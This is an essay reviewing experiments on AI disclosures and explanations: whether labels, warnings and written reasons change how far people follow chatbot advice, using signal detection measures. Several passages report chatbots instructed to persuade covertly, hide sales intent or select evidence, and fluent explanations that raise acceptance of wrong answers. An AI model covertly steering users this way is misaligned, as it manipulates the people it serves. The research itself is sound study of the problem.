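Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and how. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) introduced the idea to explain how consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use what they learn to cope with them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as literacy in common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them.

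People can cope with persuasion without resisting it. A shopper who recognises a sales pitch might walk away, ask for a discount, or buy what she came in for. Persuasion knowledge is useful because it lets her pursue her own aims while the seller pursues theirs.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 61 papers on disclosures in places such as blogs, magazines and films. They distinguish recognising that something is an advertisement from understanding that somebody made it to change your attitude or sell you something. Disclosures increased both, and they also lowered people's opinion of the brand. When the researchers traced how these effects came about, they found that the change in opinion came from understanding the intent, while recognition only made people more likely to remember the brand.

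The same distinction applies to the chatbot disclosures. The AI label disclosed identity, which people already knew. The book labels disclosed sponsorship and may have produced recognition without much understanding. The full card in the British experiment disclosed intent, and people who saw it scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, the largest relative effect on any outcome.

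| Disclosure | What people could learn from it | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | They are talking to an AI | None detected |
| Sponsorship (Salvi and colleagues) | The chatbot will promote some books, and which ones | From 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |
| Intent (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The chatbot's goal, position and instructions | Cut by about half |
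| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may select their evidence | Cut by about 46% |
| Partisan bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | The chatbot's training favours the other side | Cut by up to 28% |
| Purpose of a default, volunteered (Paunov and colleagues, Study 2) | Why the researchers preselected an option | Increased, from 44% to 71% |

Persuasion knowledge explains most of this table but not the last row, where participants understood the default's purpose and followed it more.

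### Why disclosure cuts both ways

New information seems to be necessary for a disclosure to work, but it doesn't determine whether people become more or less likely to follow the nudge. A lack of new information may explain why the AI label failed. But the book labels also had little effect, even though they told most people something new: only 22% of those who used the same chatbot without labels noticed any bias. In the second default study, half of the people who got no explanation could already pick out the default's purpose, compared with about 80% of those who got either explanation. The two explanations were equally informative, but only the voluntary one clearly raised compliance.

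Whether people share the purpose may be a better explanation. Most of the default experiments promote things that participants approve of or don't mind, such as research, charity or the environment, so hearing the purpose gives them a reason to cooperate. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closest to testing this directly, because ChatGPT had the same instructions whichever message people read. People were more open to persuasion when told that AI models have biases in no particular direction, which their developers try to correct, than when told that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

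The British experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. If people resist only purposes they don't share, the full card should have had less effect on participants who already supported the policy, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant difference between supporters and opponents. This may be because the purpose on the card was to change the reader's opinion while hiding the attempt, which even someone who agrees with the policy can dislike.

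The amount of detail may matter too, since the full card was much more specific than a "Sponsored" label. But Orchinik and Rand's second experiment found no significant difference between people who saw only the general warning and people who also saw a note on which side the chatbot would argue. The book labels were also quite specific, identifying every sponsored book.

Unlike the book labels, the warnings that worked against political persuasion described the method. The general warning mentioned selective evidence, and the full card reproduced the instructions. Someone who has read that a chatbot may emphasise one side knows to ask what the other side would say. This may be why the warnings worked, but it is a guess, because no experiment here has isolated the effect of describing the method. It would fit the finding that the chatbot sold books largely by underselling the alternatives.

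The political experiments also differ from the others in that participants had just reported an opinion on the issue, so when they learned that a chatbot was trying to sway them, they had an earlier view to defend. Someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels, or between a 9-minute study and a 12-minute one, usually has no such view. A preselected box also gives people no arguments to rebut.

Older research on warnings partly supports this. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, reviewed experiments in which people learned that somebody was about to try to influence them. When the topic was involving and had immediate consequences, or once the message had arrived, people bolstered their own views and resisted. On less involving topics, the warning moved them towards agreement before they heard any arguments.

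Most procedural suggestions probably resemble the defaults and the novels. A programmer rarely has a settled opinion about whether to stop at 5:40 or 6:15, and "let's stop here" gives her nothing to rebut. If the assistant adds "this suggestion is here to protect your evenings", the experiments give little reason to expect her to resist. She is more likely to find the suggestion considerate and stop. She is more likely to resist if she has already decided to finish all six bugs, or if the disclosed purpose is to save the company money.

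### Why compliance doesn't settle the question

Disclosing a chatbot's intent reduces persuasion, and disclosing a default sometimes increases compliance, but neither result shows whether people gained or lost control.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who resisted the chatbot's arguments were more likely to keep a belief that most economists think is wrong. The warning they had read made them less responsive to good arguments, although they engaged with the arguments and made up their own minds, which sounds like control. The chatbot always argued for the economists' view, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned people would be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

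Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment has the same gap. A card that halves the persuasive effect of every argument, sound or unsound, makes people less inclined to accept arguments but no better at telling which are sound. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and call for research on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. For the programmer, the equivalent would be a notice that makes her dismiss every later "let's stop here", including the one at midnight when she is about to delete the wrong database.

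A person can also resist a nudge without controlling the decision. Someone who reliably does the opposite of what a salesman wants is almost as easy to steer as someone who obeys, once the salesman notices.

Compliance was about 20 points lower with the chatbot that hid its attempts to sell books than with the one that had no instruction to hide them, but people were also less likely to notice the influence. With the hidden version, 15% reported a bias, compared with 22% for the other. Noticing is one of the abilities that make up decision authority, so people had less control in that respect, even though fewer of them complied. Similarly, the covert political chatbot barely influenced anyone, but its users hadn't agreed to eight weeks of it.

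Higher compliance is just as ambiguous. Suppose two people keep the preselected 11-minute study after reading the volunteered explanation. One thinks the research is worthwhile. The other would rather finish early, but the message is so friendly that opting out feels rude, much as people felt awkward about refusing advisers who had disclosed a bonus. Both count as compliance in the experiment, but only the first person has used the disclosure to act on her own aims. A reader who sees the "Sponsored" label and takes the book anyway because she likes the sound of it has also made her own choice. Another who chooses the same book without noticing the label hasn't had the same chance to do so.

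A disclosure could work very well and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose an assistant says "let's stop here" and explains that it is trying to keep sessions under two hours. This gives a programmer who wants her evenings free a better reason to stop, and a colleague with a release due tomorrow a better reason to carry on. If both act on those reasons, their decisions improve, but the acceptance rate may not change. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to know what people wanted before the suggestion appeared. The British experiment recorded something similar when it measured people's support for the policy before the chat. The card seems to have reduced the chatbot's influence on both supporters and opponents, so people seem more likely to have discounted whatever the chatbot said than to have judged its arguments by their own aims.

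## How explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

Changes in political opinion are a poor test of whether people can tell good arguments from bad, because nobody can mark the opinions right or wrong. Experiments on factual advice can show more directly whether a stated reason helps people reject wrong advice.

In four recent experiments, explaining an AI's advice mostly didn't protect user control. People who read a written reason tended to follow the AI more, and part of the increase came from accepting advice they should have rejected. All four experiments tested explanations of the advice, not disclosure of the rule that triggers a nudge or of the nudge's purpose.

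### Adding a paragraph of reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the person ended up agreeing with it.

They then ran a larger experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it supplied an explanation for all 12 questions they used.

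| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The wrong answer to these questions usually seemed more plausible.

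Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, so people's overall score went up slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Kim and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two increases, so the higher score doesn't establish that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which brought the overall score to 52.6%.

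People also seem to have stopped looking for problems once they had an explanation. They rated Theta's justification 5.5 out of 7, whether its answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The drop in questions may matter more for users' control over their decisions than the rise in agreement, because asking a follow-up question is one of the few ways users can discover bad advice.

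Some people did read closely. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted these contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions and is less reliable than the rest of the experiment.

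Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written to be more or less persuasive. They gave 320 people short tables of facts about a student or a worker and asked them to predict whether the student had passed a class or whether the worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned whether they had been right after each of their 20 answers, so they could notice how often the AI was wrong, unlike Kim and colleagues' participants.

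People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. A mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but borderline effect, and an extreme one had a smaller effect. None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy.

Accuracy stayed flat even though people followed GPT-4o more often. Because it was right roughly 70% of the time, they should have scored a little higher even without being more selective. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but if explanations greatly improved people's judgement on this task, the improvement should have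 shown up.

### Lay people and doctors

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports the largest losses. In the first of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographed moles was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two.

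The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) compared four kinds of AI help, and each participant got one. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw only that. The others also saw either a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

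| Kind of help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation moved people furthest in both directions. In the terms used earlier, it strengthened their acceptance bias.

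Lay people still improved the most overall with written explanations, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right about ten moles in 12. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. On those figures, the explanation would raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI. Someone who cares only about her average score should therefore want the explanation from any reasonably good AI, even if it makes her worse at catching its mistakes.

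But all mistakes count equally in the average, even though a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles. The people who deferred most also had the most to gain from help. Those who answered every case wrong when the AI was wrong had scored 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for everyone else.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with a list of 445 conditions to help them type. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians gained 17.7 points when a written explanation was added to the prediction and 25.8 with the prediction alone, although this difference was not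 statistically significant.

According to Xu, the two groups differ because a doctor usually has a diagnosis in mind and compares the explanation with what she already knows. A lay person has little to compare it with, so "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them," as Xu put it in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

This is plausible, but the physicians' result supports it less than it appears to. Without AI, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could fall much further.

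The researchers tried to rule out the difference in difficulty as an explanation by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the physicians. This suggests that experience helps, but the researchers counted someone as deferential if all of their correct answers were on images the AI had also got right. On a task this hard, many people would meet that definition without deferring to the AI. Physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points.

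Specialists may even benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average still rose, as Xu's account predicts for people with plenty of knowledge to check an explanation against.

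### Proposals with no answer key

Expertise made no such difference when people judged proposals on both factual and subjective criteria. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 proposals for a global health competition were good enough for the next round. Participants worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

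When the AI gave a rationale, screeners followed its advice 12 percentage points more often on the subjective criteria, but not significantly more often on the objective ones. The pattern was the same for experts and community screeners. "Expert" meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, so some may have known little about health care. But even a health care specialist may have no firm standard for checking a rationale that says a proposal isn't innovative enough.

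The team has since changed its view of the experiment. The title of the 2024 version suggested that rationales might be an advantage, and *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary by Harvard Business School's AI Institute, described recommendations with rationales as "particularly effective" because screeners followed them more. The researchers then compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no AI, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. The researchers also warned that rationales might make screeners more likely to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

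The latest version is even more critical of rationales, finding that bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions and recommendations with rationales did not (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when the expert panel wanted to keep it. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against the AI.

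It isn't clear how much the rationales increased overall agreement with the AI. The technology consultancy Okoone reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% for screeners who never saw the recommendation. If that is right, most of the extra agreement came from seeing a recommendation, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. The benchmark is also less objective than in the other experiments, because it came from four experts and a "wrong" rejection is one they disagreed with.

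Even so, people's greater willingness to follow the AI looked like a benefit when the researchers measured agreement, and like a problem once they had a benchmark to compare the decisions with. Many companies that add explanations to their products have data only on agreement.

### Why a poor reason can still work

One explanation is that people react to being given a reason and pay little attention to its content. The classic evidence is an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. An experimenter approached people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

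| Size of the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour but did nothing for the large one. People who retell the study often leave out the result for the large favour, but it is at least as important, because it suggests that people start to pay attention to a reason when saying yes will inconvenience them.

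The study was also small. Only 15 people heard the small request without a reason, and another 15 heard it with the empty one, so the famous difference between the groups was only five people. Later results have been mixed. Valerie Folkes reported in 1985 that people were less willing to agree, even to small favours, if the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have been listening to the reason. But in 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a prototype that recommended meals, and people trusted it about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one, though there were only 30 participants across three groups.

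The newer experiments provide some support for the idea. Kim and colleagues' participants rated justifications for right and wrong answers equally highly, and 28 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. They treated a missing reason as a warning sign, much as people treat the presence of a reason as grounds for trust. In the skin experiment, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. But content must matter to some extent, because fewer people agreed with explanations that contradicted themselves.

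People may also mistake fluent writing for competence, which is the explanation Xu and colleagues favour for their results. People have to interpret a heat map or compare a set of similar images themselves, but a paragraph links visible features to a conclusion for them. A paragraph can also change what people see, since a mole's ambiguous border may start to look irregular once someone has read that it is. However, the four kinds of help differed in more than fluency. The paragraph also contained claims that the heat map didn't, so the experiment can't show that the fluent writing itself persuaded people.

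Marusich and colleagues come closer to isolating style, since their three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level. The more persuasive versions did not increase reliance further, which counts against polish as the cause. Reliance was highest with the neutral explanation and fell back with the extreme one, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. All three versions were fluent, however, so better rhetoric may add nothing once an explanation is fluent enough. Coherence may matter more than eloquence. Lane and colleagues traced screeners' agreement partly to how consistent a rationale was across criteria, and inconsistency made some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspicious.

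The effort of checking is the best documented of these mechanisms. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

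People may use explanations as a substitute for checking advice, though explanations are supposed to make checking easier. In the same experiment, adding a paragraph of explanation to an answer increased the average time per question by at most ten seconds. Most people can't have read the paragraph carefully and also thought about the question for as long as they would have without it. The participants had little reason to try harder, because they all received $3.75 regardless of how many questions they got right.

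Putting more effort into evaluating an AI's advice helps only if that effort can reveal a flaw. Lane and colleagues used screeners' mouse movements to measure how deeply they engaged with the AI's advice. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. When the grounds were subjective, screeners who engaged more were more likely to agree with the AI.

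The last mechanism, a shift of responsibility to the AI, has the least evidence. A screener who rejects a promising proposal can point to the AI's written rationale if anyone complains. This could explain why rationales had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection. But people also tend to give more weight to negative information than to positive, which would produce the same pattern. None of the four experiments seems to have tested whether people felt less responsible.

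In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and could choose whether to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. The explanation could reveal that race or gender had played a part. People were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid. They seem to have preferred to follow a profitable recommendation without learning something that would make them uncomfortable about following it. So a reason may relieve people of responsibility when it supports what they are about to do, but it can also add to their responsibility, and some people would then rather not read it. Having money at stake therefore doesn't guarantee that people will examine an explanation.

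### "Because you will work better rested"

Suppose the assistant in the programmer's editor displays "Let's stop here, because you will work better rested." The advice comes with an explanation, as it did in the four experiments. But no fact settles whether she should stop at 5:40 with five bugs left, as one would settle a question about the population of Brazil.

The reason can also be true while the suggestion is wrong for the programmer. Most people work better rested, but she may have a release due tonight. An attentive reader could catch the mistake about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the explanation. Even a careful reading of the sentence about rest would reveal no error, because the sentence is true and only leaves out her release.

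The effect of merely being given a reason seems the most likely to carry over. Stopping usually feels like a small favour, and she can grant it by doing nothing. If the photocopier results are a guide, almost any sensible-sounding reason would be enough when little depends on the decision. If stopping meant missing a deadline, she would probably consider whether the reason was any good.

Fluency should matter less here, because a single clause is too short to impress her much. A paragraph about her typing speed, her error rate and research on fatigue might bring the effect back. But the short explanation is still vague in the way that lay people found convincing in the skin experiment, and it would fit almost any user on almost any evening.

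Finding out whether Theta was right took a click and an extra minute, but the programmer can tell almost effortlessly whether she is tired, and she has better information about it than the assistant does. In that respect she is more like the physician than the lay person. Her advantage is only partial, because knowing how tired she is doesn't tell her how much trouble the five bugs will cause.

When an AI tells a user "let's stop here" and adds a sentence about rest, she might stop only because refusing means another hour of work, and pay no attention to the explanation. An experiment on such a message would therefore need a group that saw only "let's stop here". Otherwise, researchers would attribute to the explanation some stopping that would have happened anyway.

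Responsibility could work in either direction. The reason may make stopping easier, because "the assistant told me to rest" is a slightly better excuse than "the assistant told me to stop" if her manager asks why the bugs went out. This wouldn't apply if she works for herself, since she has nobody to give the excuse to.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to a trigger rule, such as "This message appears after two hours of continuous work." Learning how a system works may even have the opposite effect: MIT Sloan describes research at a large fashion company in which staff accepted an algorithm's advice less often when they could see how it worked. But the researchers suggest that people who can look inside an algorithm may believe they understand it, and people who believe that could overrule good advice as readily as bad.

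## Explanations that help people judge advice

An explanation can change how well people tell good advice from bad (discrimination), how readily they accept advice regardless of its quality (acceptance bias), or both. Signal detection theory separates the two effects.

It needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. From these come a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of acceptance bias, c:

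d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts the advice if the impression is strong enough. The measure d′ is the distance between her average impressions of right and wrong advice, so a d′ of 0 means she can't tell them apart. The measure c is how strong an impression she requires, and it is 0 if she leans neither way and negative if she leans toward accepting.

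The invented person from the first section followed three of five right pieces of advice and two of five wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0. If a reason protects her, so that she follows four right and one wrong, her d′ rises to 1.68 and her c stays at 0. If a reason persuades her, so that she follows four right and three wrong, her d′ hardly changes (0.59) but her c falls to −0.55.

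### Arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides enough data to apply these formulas to real people. High-school graduates saw an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems, so they had to judge by whatever came with the answer.

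Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the raw text the model generated before answering, and the third saw a short summary of the trace instead. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues published the hit rate (which they call recall) and the accuracy for each group. Because half the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate is 1 + hit rate − 2 × accuracy. For the one-sided explanation, this rate is 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583 = 0.584. So d′ is z(0.750) − z(0.584) = 0.67 − 0.21 = 0.46, and c is −½ (0.67 + 0.21) = −0.44.

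| What came with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the table, traces did slightly better than two-sided arguments on d′, which measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, and even the one-sided explanation more than doubled the d′ of the answer alone. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved this ability and that traces and one-sided explanations were persuasive without being informative. The clearer difference is in bias. Traces and one-sided explanations made people readier to accept any answer, while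 two-sided arguments did not change their bias.

Two-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones. The summaries did the same by a smaller margin, contrary to the paper's claim that only two-sided arguments had both effects.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. These results contradict Palod and colleagues' statement that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased" false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the high rate for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell good answers from bad. That is plausible, but it implies that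 every kind of explanation helped.

They report no significance tests, and the groups are small. Each person made eight judgements, so the judgements are probably not independent. Even if they were, the margin of error on a difference between two d′ values would be about ±0.5, which is wider than any gap in the table. On the same assumption, the extra acceptance bias from the one-sided explanation is borderline significant. The experiment therefore can't rank the explanations or establish that any of them improved discrimination. It does give some reason to think that two-sided arguments avoid the extra bias.

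The traces may have helped because nobody had polished them. Participants said that 44% of the traces did not help them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted only 36% of the answers that came with these traces, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. Muddled reasoning was apparently a sign that the answer was wrong. Explanations written afterwards to defend an answer remove such signs, and participants found 83% of those explanations helpful.

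Two-sided arguments also have drawbacks. They are twice as long, and the case against a correct answer may consist of mistakes nobody has made. When the AI had solved an integral correctly, for example, the objections were slips that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of ½. A careful reader might take such a weak objection as a good sign, but a hurried one may notice only that there is an objection. People who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% correctly with the answer alone and 62% with two-sided arguments. People who thought they could solve the problem given more time went from 47% to 64%. These subgroups are very small, but it makes sense that counter-arguments would help most when people know enough to weigh them and haven't already made up their minds.

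Other tests of two-sided help have been less encouraging. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and recommends none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that tried this with people reporting illegal content online. Compared with conventional explanations, it didn't improve the reasons they gave in their reports, and it didn't stop them removing too much when the AI made "overbreadth" errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They were much more accurate than without help when the model's answer was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. Evidently, people who are shown an alternative also need some way to tell which option is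 better.

### Reasons that are quick to check

By 2022, experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI, and many researchers blamed people's cognitive biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people were making a fairly sensible choice about effort. A user can do the task herself, check the AI's reasoning, or just accept the answer. If checking is as much work as the task, she has little reason to check. In one earlier experiment, checking the AI's explanation of a reading passage took about as much effort as reading the passage.

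They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using a simulated AI that suggested the way out of a maze. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them was as hard as solving the maze. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, since people could see where a wrong route crossed a wall. The reduction was larger when the highlight changed colour at the wall, and largest in the hardest mazes. In easy mazes, highlighting made no difference, because people could find the exit without it.

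People also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers paid more, which supports the idea that they weighed the effort of checking against the possible reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) later reported that a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance among 180 people.

The maze is an unusually favourable case. Anybody can see immediately that a route through a wall is wrong, and hardly any real tasks have explanations that are so easy to check. Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers had few techniques that made checking much easier than doing the task, and suggested they might need to build some.

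Highlighting helped people judge the AI's advice because it looked different when the AI was wrong. A reason such as "Because you will work better rested" is just as quick to check, but it reads the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

Better decisions don't prove that people have used what an explanation contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text. All three kinds of explanation improved their decisions, including heat maps that highlighted words at random. The paper recommends first testing how well people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

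### Evidence in the same window

Links to sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, raising d′ from about −0.33 to 0.15, but most participants never clicked one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. People could click boxes on the same screen to reveal two documents that the AI had used. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

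Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty about it, but neither explanation significantly changed how often they followed wrong verdicts. All three groups were about equally good at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 1.0 calculated from the published averages.

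The written explanations didn't increase overreliance here, which makes this the most hopeful result about them so far. Warren and colleagues think this is because the explanations quoted the evidence, so people could notice when the AI had misread it. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's judgement. The explanations also led people to check less, with 55% to 57% of those who had one opening every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. This did no measurable harm when the documents were short and the explanations mostly reflected them. Checking less could do more harm if a company picked the quotations to suit itself, a danger Warren and colleagues also raise.

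Inspecting evidence takes time, and the session lasted about 30 minutes for eight claims. In early trials, people became so absorbed in the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers reworded the question and added a five-minute limit. People also sometimes judged the evidence poorly. They couldn't see where a document came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

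### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

People who trust an AI too much need a different explanation from people who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave participants 30 problems in a row. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned who had been right, and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

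The doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they would accept the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then made the explanation depend on the person's latest trust rating. The AI gave reasons for its answer if trust was below five, and reasons why its answer might be wrong if trust was above eight. They tested this first with a simulated AI, then with a language model that helped people answer science questions. The results below are for the language model, and cover only moments of very low or very high trust when the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

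| | Same help for everyone | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 58% | 68% |
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56% | 42% |

With the simulated AI, showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and sometimes made decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop closely reading counter-arguments that appear every time. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Falsely telling people that the AI was thinking didn't help when trust was low.

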